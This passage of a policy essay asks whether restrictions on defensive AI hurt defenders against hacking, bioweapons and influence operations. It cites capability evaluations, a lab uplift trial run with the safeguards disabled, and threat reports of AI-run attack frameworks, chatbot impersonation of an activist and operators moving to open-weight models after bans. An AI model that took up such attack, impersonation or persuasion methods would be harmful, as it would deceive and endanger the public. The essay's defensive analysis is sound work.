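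Large software makers are coping much better. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and it credits language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, also fixed more than 1,000 in a month. Microsoft can assign staff to the extra work, but much of the world's software depends on projects run by a few volunteers. If an AI reports 50 flaws a week to a project that can fix ten, the backlog grows by 40 a week, and an AI that was better at finding flaws would make it grow faster.

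Those volunteers need help with repairs. A restricted AI can draft a fix, check that the program still works and explain the change, none of which requires attacking anyone. A person who knows the software still has to accept the fix, because a bad one would reach every user. That approval would be needed even if nobody worried about AI safety, so loosening the restrictions on AI wouldn't remove the delay it causes.

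### Installing them

A fix only protects people once they install it. According to the annual review, even hackers with links to states often get in because the victim was too slow to install an available fix. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, blames decades of "doing tech on the cheap", in which organisations put off upgrades and kept using products their makers no longer support.

The NCSC now wants organisations to fix internet-facing systems within hours instead of days. An AI could work at that speed, but there are good reasons not to let it do so everywhere. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explains them in a blog post summarised in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an attack works and loses little when it doesn't. A defender's AI acts on systems that people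 are using, often without a clear sign of success, and a bad update can cause the outage the defender wanted to prevent. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

This reason for restricting defensive AI does not depend on concerns about AI takeover or deception. In its framework, the NCSC judges automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. A defender could use these criteria to reduce delays by requiring human approval only where a mistake would be harmful or hard to undo. Suppose the electricity company has 200 systems facing the internet, and an engineer needs half an hour to approve and check an update on each. One engineer would need 100 hours, or more than 12 working days. If the AI may update the 180 systems on which a mistake is harmless and easy to undo, the other 20 would require ten hours of work,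 which two engineers could finish within a day.

Some old systems can't be updated because nobody makes updates for them any more. The NCSC advises replacing such a system or taking it off the internet, and until then assuming that someone may already have broken into it. Taking a system offline can have drawbacks, though. On 21 October European governments took websites offline after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. This probably kept attackers out, but it also left the public unable to use the sites.

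Updates don't stop every attack. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that in 88% of the incidents at large organisations, the attackers got in by exploiting public-facing applications or remote services, by phishing, or by misusing valid accounts. A criminal who has an employee's password can still get into a fully updated system. CISA therefore recommends logins that phishing can't defeat, and accounts with no more permissions than they need. Setting these up is administrative work, so the company's AI needs no offensive ability to do it.

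### Noticing intruders and shutting them out

A restricted AI is well suited to detection because it can read logs continuously without changing anything. Current attack frameworks are also fairly easy to detect, because they produce sudden bursts of activity that people rarely would. *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) lists some of the signs the FBI published, such as several new accounts appearing within seconds. However, some attackers already disguise their traffic with labels such as "authorized", and the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be harder to notice.

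Once the AI notices an intruder, someone has to act quickly. Canadian officials dealt with incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to controlling privileged cloud accounts in less than three hours. A ten-minute wait for approval leaves plenty of time when an engineer is on duty, but if nobody is on duty from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., the attackers have more than twice as long as they need.

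The FBI therefore wants basic containment, such as cancelling stolen logins and isolating affected systems, to run automatically and be reviewed by staff afterwards. This contradicts Chismon's rule that a person should weigh each action. The FBI is right about actions that are small and easy to reverse. If the AI wrongly cancels one login, an employee can't work until morning, which is much better than leaving a thief inside the network. Chismon's rule is safer for actions like cutting off a substation's control system, which could do more damage than the intruder. CISA's advice allows for both, since it asks organisations to test and approve containment measures before an attack and to name the people who may use them.

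Attackers can also exploit automatic containment. A gang that can make hundreds of employees look like intruders could trick the AI into locking them all out. The company could reduce this risk by capping the number of logins the AI may cancel in an hour without approval.

### Recovering

Recovery depends on backups, rehearsed plans and experienced people. A restricted AI can help with much of the routine work, such as using logs to trace what the intruder touched. In October, people were in short supply. On 29 October alone, Sygnia, an Israeli firm that helps victims of hacking, turned away as many companies as it had from January to June. Palo Alto Networks, another security firm, described an acute lack of capacity across the industry.

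The criminals had the same problem, because AI had helped them break into more companies than they could extort. When one American company agreed to pay a ransom, the gang replied that it was too busy and would return when it had capacity. That limit may not last if criminals automate the negotiations too.

### Who is protected

The first half of the split thesis holds so far for well-run organisations. The NCSC says that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. A well-run organisation installs fixes quickly, protects its logins and watches its network, all of which it can do with an AI that refuses to attack anyone. The thesis will face a harder test in 2027 if open-weight models can by then break into networks as well defended as Zero Energy.

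Small firms, hospitals and local governments are in a worse position. CISA's list of measures includes storing logs centrally and having people monitor them, setting up barriers inside the network, and practising regularly for incidents. A town council with two technicians can't do all of that. It may also depend on an old system that gets no updates and that it can't afford to replace. In a hospital, switching off a machine can also interrupt treatment. CISA has helped victims that include state and local governments. In Japan, Kyushu University and its hospital reported in October that intruders may have obtained personal data.

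However, size alone doesn't protect anyone. The American departments of Defense, Treasury and Justice, the CIA and the FBI all disclosed breaches within a few weeks in the autumn. Greig doesn't attribute all of these to AI, and states may have carried out some of them. Large organisations also attract more attackers and have more forgotten systems for a framework to find. A government department has far more resources than a gang, but that doesn't protect an old server the department never spends money to replace.

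Removing the restrictions on defensive AI would do little for the town council. The council's weak points are already known or easy to find, so an AI with more freedom to attack would mostly add to a list of repairs that nobody has time to make. The council would gain more from letting its AI install routine updates overnight and from getting outside help.

Britain is starting to provide some of this help. The NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected break-ins in the year to August 2026. The government has also allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned network of AI agents that would work inside organisations across the country. That phase will concentrate on detecting and blocking attacks, so the council will still have to find the money to replace its old system. Chismon cautions against waiting for defensive agents because they aren't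 yet reliable enough.

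## Small attackers and biological weapons

Victims of hacking can usually repair much of the damage, but victims of a pathogen (a virus or microbe that causes disease) may not be able to. If a terrorist cell released one that spread easily between people, a single release could do permanent harm without further effort by the cell. If each infected person infected two others within five days, ten initial cases would lead to more than 10,000 new ones by day 50.

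A large lead in resources gives less protection against this kind of harm. When the defender has 1,000 times the attacker's resources, restrictions that halve the defender's effectiveness add only 0.1 percentage points to the attacker's chance of success in the ratio formula. That extra risk means an average loss of $1,000 per attempt if the attacker wants a $1 million ransom, but 10,000 expected deaths per attempt if the attacker wants a pandemic that kills ten million people. The risk also grows with the number of groups that try, since one success is enough to cause the pandemic.

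These figures describe the worst case. Most would-be attackers have no realistic way to start a pandemic, and some biological weapons, such as anthrax, rarely spread between people. An anthrax attack, like a bombing, would mostly harm the people directly exposed to it.

Defence against a pathogen is also physical and slow. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published in January 2020, but US regulators didn't authorise it until December. Trials, manufacturing and review took almost all of that time. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days, so a defender can have much better AI than its attacker and still be unprotected for most of a year.

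### Tests on paper and on screen

How worried a defender should be depends on how much AI helps people who couldn't otherwise make a biological weapon. The evidence conflicts, partly because researchers have tested different things.

Models do very well on tests of knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 279 expert-written questions on laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virologists on VCT questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A related test covers pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use as weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the model Beam scored 61% on this test, compared with 31% for human experts.

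The same report warns that the VCT measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Beam also answered only the 107 questions that don't need images, although people doing lab work constantly have to judge what things look like.

A model's knowledge helps an amateur only if the amateur can extract it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study in which novices worked on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them, so the novices weren't getting the models' full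 performance.

AI companies run their own trials, and the results have become more worrying. In 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students. The model improved the accuracy of their written answers by less than one point out of ten, a difference that was not statistically significant. In 2026 Anthropic ran a trial for Claude Mythos Preview with biologists who had PhD-level training. They earned 64% of the marks with a model and 37% with only the internet, though even the best plans weren't fully workable.

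Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. At CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. At CB-2, it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at CB-1 but below CB-2, though this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gave that model the same rating in September. Three weeks later, Anthropic also gave Opus 5.5 this rating and found that the model's recurring failures limit its use as a substitute for scarce experts.

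### The trial in a real laboratory

None of these tests involved laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with almost no laboratory experience work in a laboratory for eight weeks. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the best models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers switched off. Both groups worked without any teaching on five tasks, which used a harmless virus and together modelled how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence.

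Only four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The models seemed to help most with growing human cells, where 69% succeeded with them and 55% without, but even this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial doesn't rule out a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group to finish, but so few people did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with models also tended to get further through each procedure before they failed or ran out of time. But the study gave participants a working laboratory and supplies, which a terrorist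 would have to obtain without attracting attention.

Models helped a lot on screen but little in the laboratory, possibly because laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only through practice, or because the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and conversations for one task, in which they had to choose the right materials and then assemble them. The original analysis credited 56 people in the model group with the right choice, and 12 of them succeeded, a rate of 21%. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, which raises the success rate at the bench to 41%. A lack of hands-on skill therefore seems to explain less of the failure than the original count suggested.

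Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the failure to mistakes that 2025 models made but 2026 models no longer make, so the trial offers less reassurance about current models. However, the 41% figure may overstate the novices' ability, because those who chose correctly were perhaps also more careful in the lab.

Biologists disagree about how much attackers' inexperience protects against biological weapons. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) found a weakness in the AI models. For *LabBench*, they gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked what to do next. The best agents met only about 41% of the grading criteria, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. Choosing the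 next step in original research is probably harder than repeating published work, so this weakness protects better against new weapons than against known ones.

Nobody appears to have repeated the laboratory trial with 2026 models, or run a similar one with people who already have laboratory experience. Trained people may matter more than novices, because they can recognise a wrong answer and have less to learn. Even a large uplift might not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged a human-caused outbreak twice as likely given a future finding of fivefold uplift.

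### Stopping an attack before a release

Safeguards on closed models can stop an attacker at the planning stage by withholding help, so here the restriction is itself a defence. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, adds that the blocked users included state-backed research groups. This doesn't establish that any of them was building a weapon, but they were trained scientists, whom the studies of novices don't cover.

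The safeguards also obstruct defenders. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, an automated filter sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower filter in August that reduced these diversions by about 85%, mainly for everyday health and educational questions. The filter still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so Anthropic considered Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

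It is hard to separate dangerous biological uses of AI from legitimate ones more precisely. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, reports a Google DeepMind researcher's warning that the information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also be used to make a weapon. To address this, Anthropic gives vetted researchers a version with looser safeguards. Vaccine laboratories with this access lose little, but the rest have to use the weaker model.

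Safeguards on closed models work only until attackers can download an open-weight model that is good enough. If open-weight models trail in biology by the four to ten months that researchers have measured for other abilities, they would match the Mythos 5 of June 2026 between October 2026 and April 2027. The lag in biology could be quite different, but a defender shouldn't plan to rely on safeguards alone much beyond those dates.

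An attacker who gets past this stage may need to order synthetic DNA. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone with federal life-science funding to buy DNA, and the benchtop machines that print it, only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) reports that suppliers must verify their customers and check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA, with a tool that NIST, the US standards agency, has tested. They must also report suspicious orders, and the machines must refuse jobs that a screening tool hasn't authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

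The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and a terrorist is unlikely to have a federal research grant. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further objections from biosecurity experts: the rules apply only in the United States, don't cover the machines that laboratories already own, and give NIST a lot of work without guaranteed funding. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers might still adopt the rules to keep access to American customers.

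The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from one Republican and one Democrat, would direct the Commerce Department to write binding screening rules. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of companies that make DNA are among the signatories of an open letter supporting mandatory screening, described in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

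Even good screening coverage would leave gaps. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screen and 90% of those recognise a dangerous order, a buyer who picks a supplier at random is caught 72% of the time, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen is never caught this way. Monrad and colleagues therefore want suppliers and governments to withhold details that would help an attacker find the weak suppliers. Reports to the authorities also help, because they make repeated attempts dangerous for the attacker.

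A restricted AI can do most of this screening. Comparing an order with a list of dangerous sequences requires no offensive action, and if a person reviews each alarm, the worst result for an honest customer is usually a delay. Screeners need a model that will discuss pathogens, so a general ban on virology questions would block them as well as attackers. They also have to deal with AI-designed sequences that don't resemble anything on the list. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a watermark in AI-designed proteins without impairing their function. The watermark could help screeners recognise designs from cooperating developers, but an attacker could use a tool that doesn't add one.

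The attacker then has to do the laboratory work, and a defender's AI can do little about that. Lack of skill stops people only until they learn, and better models, training videos and more convenient equipment all lower this barrier for honest students and terrorists alike.

### Finding an outbreak and treating people

After a release, finding the outbreak ten days sooner means a quarter as many new cases when the response begins, at the growth rate in the earlier example. AI can search hospital records, laboratory results and wastewater data for unusual patterns. The epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina writes in Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) that AI is changing how public health agencies develop such surveillance.

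Restrictions do very little harm at this stage. If an AI has to wait six hours for an epidemiologist to confirm an alarm, new cases grow by less than 4% in the meantime. If a city tests its wastewater weekly instead of daily, detection can be delayed by six days, during which new cases more than double. A government with limited money would do better to pay for more samples than to remove the human check.

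A weaker or slower model would delay vaccine design during an outbreak, but the Covid-19 example suggests that this delay would be a small part of the total response time. Limits on biology assistance probably do more harm before an outbreak, when researchers spend years developing antiviral drugs and vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. Vetted access can reduce this harm, but small laboratories and those in poorer countries may find it harder to get.

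Some of the best protection needs no AI. Good respirators and ventilation reduce the spread of almost any airborne pathogen, including unidentified ones, but only if people have bought and installed them beforehand. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 quotes, regards DNA screening as necessary but wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness. These would also help against natural pandemics, so they are worth having even if nobody attempts an attack.

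### Why states have achieved more than terrorists

History is somewhat reassuring about small groups. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday sect, had members with scientific training and, by some estimates, assets of up to $1 billion, far more than a typical terrorist group has. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to make and spread biological weapons, but it is not known to have killed anyone with them. But in 1995 it killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground with a chemical weapon, the nerve agent sarin.

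The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, including experienced scientists, and produced working weapons. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people.

The sect had plenty of money, so money alone doesn't explain the difference. The Soviet programme also had skilled people, specialised facilities and years to learn from failure without police intervention. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 fit this explanation. The FBI concluded that they came from a scientist at an army laboratory, which would mean that one person with a state's training and materials did what the sect could not. Outside experts later questioned how much the scientific evidence proved.

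AI might have helped Aum by pointing out its mistakes, so the sect's failure becomes less reassuring as models improve. A modern sect would still need a laboratory, materials and people who could work in secret for a long time. It might recruit members who had learned the necessary skills in a state programme or a conflict zone.

A state programme can get round most of the barriers that stop a small group, such as AI developers' safeguards and DNA suppliers' checks, because it may have its own AI, make its own DNA and employ experts. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports on a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence and concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, while a state mostly has to be deterred. International law obliges states to keep biological weapons away from terrorists.

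States have strong reasons not to release a contagious pathogen. It could cross the border and kill their own people, and vaccinating the population in advance would be hard to hide. These reasons are weaker for a weapon that doesn't spread, and they don't prevent accidents like the one in Sverdlovsk. A sect that expects the end of the world may not care about any of these reasons. So for contagious diseases, the most capable attackers are probably the least willing to attack. A defender therefore has more to fear from AI that makes a reckless small group competent than from AI that makes a state programme somewhat better.

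## Small attackers and influence campaigns

A lie spreads less reliably than a pathogen because people can ignore, disbelieve or forget it. An influence operation, which tries to change what people think or do while hiding who is behind it, therefore needs an audience as well as a message. AI can now produce the message almost for free, but finding people who will listen is still difficult, especially for a small group.

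Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes nine operations that used its model Claude, some of them run by very few people. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to run a fake news service. One program requested stories in fixed batches, and another queued the finished videos for YouTube. The operation produced at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories. LKM, a French advertising agency, ran about 70 fake local news sites in roughly 20 languages and used more than 250 fake accounts to comment on the articles.

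AI can also impersonate someone in live conversation. People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had Claude read roughly 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts and then pose as the activist to talk politics with the activist's contacts. Software can continue as many of these conversations as people will reply to, rather than the few a human impostor can manage at a time.

### How far a conversation moves people

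*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this kind of persuasion. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models that tried to change their minds. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

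Ten times the computing power made models only about 1.6 points more persuasive. Training for persuasion could add more. The researchers had a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, write at least 12 replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with one version of GPT-4o. The second model was also a version of GPT-4o, so the experiment doesn't prove that a gang could do this on a laptop. But open-weight models have improved a lot since, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems without any developer's safeguards.

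Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear, added less than one point. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better, moving people 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But with this instruction, only 62% of the claims made by the most persuasive version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other instructions. The errors were probably a side effect, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive.

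The following year, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with people in 18,978 conversations. The AI moved opinions by about 13 points, against 8 for champion debaters and 5 for ordinary people. In a test with real money, people who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group did, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

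When the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. But a campaign may only need the effect to last until people act, and *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour such as signing petitions.

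### Finding an audience

The researchers paid their participants, and a typical conversation in the 2026 study lasted 14 minutes. Few strangers online will give a campaign that much time. If its posts reach 100,000 people, one in 100 replies, and one in ten of those who reply stays for a full conversation, the campaign gets 100 full conversations. Making the model 20% more persuasive is then worth about as much as 20 more conversations. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI said that AI doesn't help operators with their main challenge, distribution (Michigan Public, 2024).

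Investigators rate an influence campaign's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One (a single community on one platform) to Six. None of the first five operations that OpenAI exposed scored above Two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Later operations have reached more people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake research institute whose website listed famous academics as its experts. The institute had copied 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked. Its social media posts got few views, but related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

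In the operation with the widest reach so far, Russian operatives used a simpler trick. They posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) says a Polish outlet then reported on one school's event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) says this was the first operation OpenAI had rated Five. The operatives used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors.

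The table combines ratings by Anthropic and OpenAI.

| Who ran it | What it did | Category |
|---|---|---|
| One operator in Kenya | Wrote political posts in batches of 50 | One |
| Operators in China | Posted on one platform, including false claims of a ChatGPT data leak | One |
| French advertising agency | Published at least 8,913 articles on fake news sites | Two |
| Istanbul technology company | Ran about 1,000 fake accounts aimed at Malaysia | Two |
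| MEK-linked group | Impersonated an activist and used its own broadcasters | Two |
| One person in Bangladesh | Invented about 300 news stories | Three |
| Three Iranian state bodies | Spread propaganda through sympathetic channels | Three |
| Operator linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Ran about 300 accounts and a fake human rights group | Three |
| Russian operators of the fake institute | Promoted Russia and criticised Western countries | Low Three |
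| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Supplied a radio station with daily content | Four |
| Russian operators in Latin America | Deceived schools and ran a fake think tank | Five |

The ratings measure how far content spread, not how many people it persuaded. The Bangladeshi operation got the same rating as three Iranian state bodies because its videos appeared on several platforms, although Anthropic found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them. Both operations rated above Three were Russian, but the Peruvian deception needed little more than a convincing email address, which a small group could also set up.

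OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established media reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts. An Iranian operation, apparently run commercially for a client, used AI to write articles under seven invented names and got almost 100 of them into small outlets around the world. Nimmo's 2024 point therefore applies less to editors, who may accept a well-written article from a stranger, than to ordinary readers.

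Exposed campaigns may also be unrepresentative. Anthropic sometimes bans an operation before it has built an audience, which makes the operation's reach look low. Operators who run open-weight models don't appear in these reports unless someone else catches them. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic has seen people move to open-weight models after it banned them or blocked their requests.

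### What a restricted AI can still do

Coordination is hard to hide, and finding it requires no offensive action. The French agency's sites were exposed because they published nearly identical articles within three minutes of each other. Their shared hosting also let investigators connect about 70 apparently independent newsrooms to one account. An AI can search public posts for such patterns and pass the results to a person. Waiting a day for that person's approval matters little in a campaign that lasts months, though it could matter a good deal in the last days before an election.

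Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) explains that the company removes networks for misrepresenting who they are, whatever opinions they post, so the defender doesn't have to decide which political claims are true. Meta's systems block most advertisements from Doppelganger, a persistent Russian campaign, before anyone sees them, but finding out who is paying for a campaign is harder.

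Telling the public about AI persuasion is another permitted defence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation does help.

But warnings can also make honest chatbots less persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic belief they held that most economists reject. ChatGPT was less persuasive if people had first read that it was politically biased. An attacker could spread the same suspicion about a health ministry's chatbot.

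The ministry would also probably lose much of the benefit of that chatbot if an official had to approve every message. The AI's advantage over debaters came largely from volume, because it wrote replies of about 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The ministry could avoid this problem by having officials approve the facts in advance and letting the chatbot write its own replies based on them.

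### Are the bans a handicap?

Free societies normally bar their governments from covertly persuading citizens or monitoring everything they say. Anthropic's rules for Claude similarly prohibit networks of fake accounts and surveillance without consent.

These bans leave gaps. A fake activist who chats privately with 30 people produces no burst of identical posts to detect. A government might notice if it read every private message, but otherwise it relies on one of the 30 to become suspicious and report the activist.

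But mass surveillance would flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a country has 50 million social media accounts, of which 5,000 belong to covert foreign operators, and an AI classifies 99% of accounts correctly. It would flag 4,950 operators and about 500,000 ordinary users, so 99% of its suspects would be innocent. To check them all, investigators would have to examine the political opinions of half a million citizens.

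The same software can also help suppress opposition. An Iranian unit used Claude to analyse hundreds of thousands of posts and chose 39 opposition accounts to monitor. The Istanbul company behind the Malaysian operation presented its platform as a defence against disinformation and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

A less intrusive tool is Sago, a chatbot that checks suspicious messages for signs of a scam. It analyses only what people forward to it, so it needs no general access to their conversations. A similar service for political messages could cover part of the gap, although it wouldn't help people who suspect nothing.

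The case for covert counter-persuasion is that a ministry that identifies itself may struggle to win people back if an attacker's AI can out-argue champion debaters while posing as a neighbour. The experiments give this only limited support. Most of the persuasive effect fades within months, so the government would have to persuade the same people repeatedly and risk exposure each time. If it were exposed, people would also find its honest announcements harder to believe.

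Covert persuasion by a government would also be objectionable even if it were never discovered, because citizens are supposed to judge their government and can't do so properly if it is secretly shaping their judgement. A foreign campaign does harm largely because it interferes with that process, and a government's own covert campaign would interfere in the same way with far more resources. The ban on covert persuasion at home is therefore part of what the defender is protecting. The ban on mass surveillance is more of a trade, in which society accepts missing some campaigns in return for being able to speak freely.

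The argument is weaker abroad, because a democracy that secretly answered Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic wouldn't be deceiving its own voters. But listeners there also have an interest in knowing who is addressing them, and stories spread across borders, as the one from Peru did. An openly funded radio station avoids both problems, though it may need years to win an audience.

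### Damage that builds up slowly

A hacker can stop a company's work in an evening, and one release of a pathogen could start a pandemic, but a single influence campaign rarely does decisive harm. The main exception is a close election. Suppose a candidate leads by 10,000 votes, so an attacker needs 5,000 people to switch sides. If one in 20 full conversations changes a vote, the attacker needs 100,000 of them shortly before polling day. Software could conduct that many conversations, but few small groups could get 100,000 voters to take part. A fabricated recording might spread faster if popular accounts or established media repeated it.

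More often the damage accumulates, as people hear the same claims for years or stop trusting any source. Suppose each conversation shifts someone's opinion by 10 points and 40% of the shift remains a month later. If the effects simply add up, with monthly conversations the shift just after each one would level off at about 17 points, then fade once the conversations stopped. An attacker therefore gains more from reaching the same people regularly than from sending one brilliant message.

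States are much better able to keep an audience. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, set up the radio station in the Central African Republic in 2017, according to an investigation that Anthropic cites. Doppelganger disappeared from Meta's platforms for more than a month in early 2026, then returned to target Hungary before its election. Of the covert networks that Meta has exposed, 53 came from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China, though private firms and domestic political groups run such networks too. OpenAI described one Chinese law enforcement effort as "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026).

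A state that controlled a popular chatbot would have an even larger advantage. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, some of them about politics, so the state wouldn't have to attract an audience. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that whoever controls such systems could tilt public debates by deciding which positions the models will argue for.

A rival state may well outmatch a restricted defender, mostly because it has more broadcasters, staff and patience. Lifting the restrictions on the defender's AI would mainly let the defender produce more messages, which is already easy. The defender would gain more from editors who check that their contributors are real people, and from news organisations that people trusted before the campaign began.

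## Attackers between small groups and great powers

Attackers weaker than great powers can also be patient. In October 2026, hackers whom the FBI linked to North Korea, a poor country with no frontier AI developer, carried out the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. North Korea is a middle-tier actor, stronger than a gang but weaker than a peer rival. Such attackers are hard to classify as either small groups or great powers, partly because most of them are very strong in one respect and weak in others.

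### What each kind has and lacks

Sanctioned states such as North Korea and Iran have intelligence services, hackers on government salaries and territory where foreign police can't arrest anyone. They lack frontier models, and sanctions make it hard for them to buy the chips to train any, so they use other people's AI. The Iranian propaganda and surveillance units that Anthropic caught relied on Claude. An American company could therefore see what they were doing and ban them, but it can't do either if they switch to an open-weight model.

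Some criminal syndicates have skilled hackers, money from earlier crimes and a government that leaves them alone as long as they rob foreigners. In 2019 the US Treasury accused the leader of Evil Corp, a Russian gang, of also working for Russia's security service, the FSB. If a government's protection cuts a gang's risk of arrest from 10% per attack to 1%, its chance of completing 20 attacks rises from 12% to 82%. The syndicate still has no spies or frontier model of its own, and the government can withdraw its protection at any time.

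Armed groups and drug cartels have fighters, weapons, cash and sometimes territory. Few have much expertise in hacking or AI, so the danger from them is mostly physical.

Firms that sell intrusion tools have the opposite profile. The Israeli company NSO Group sells governments Pegasus, spyware that can take over a phone. In 2021 Google's security researchers judged that one of NSO's exploits was as advanced as those they had expected from only a handful of states. Such a firm has no army, and its customers usually choose the targets. Its offices and bank accounts also make it easier to sue or sanction than a cartel. But a government with money and few hackers can buy an ability from it that would take years to build.

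### The Binance theft

Binance is the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange by trading volume. It keeps customers' coins in digital wallets, and a signing service authorises transfers out of them. The hackers spent five months working their way towards that service.

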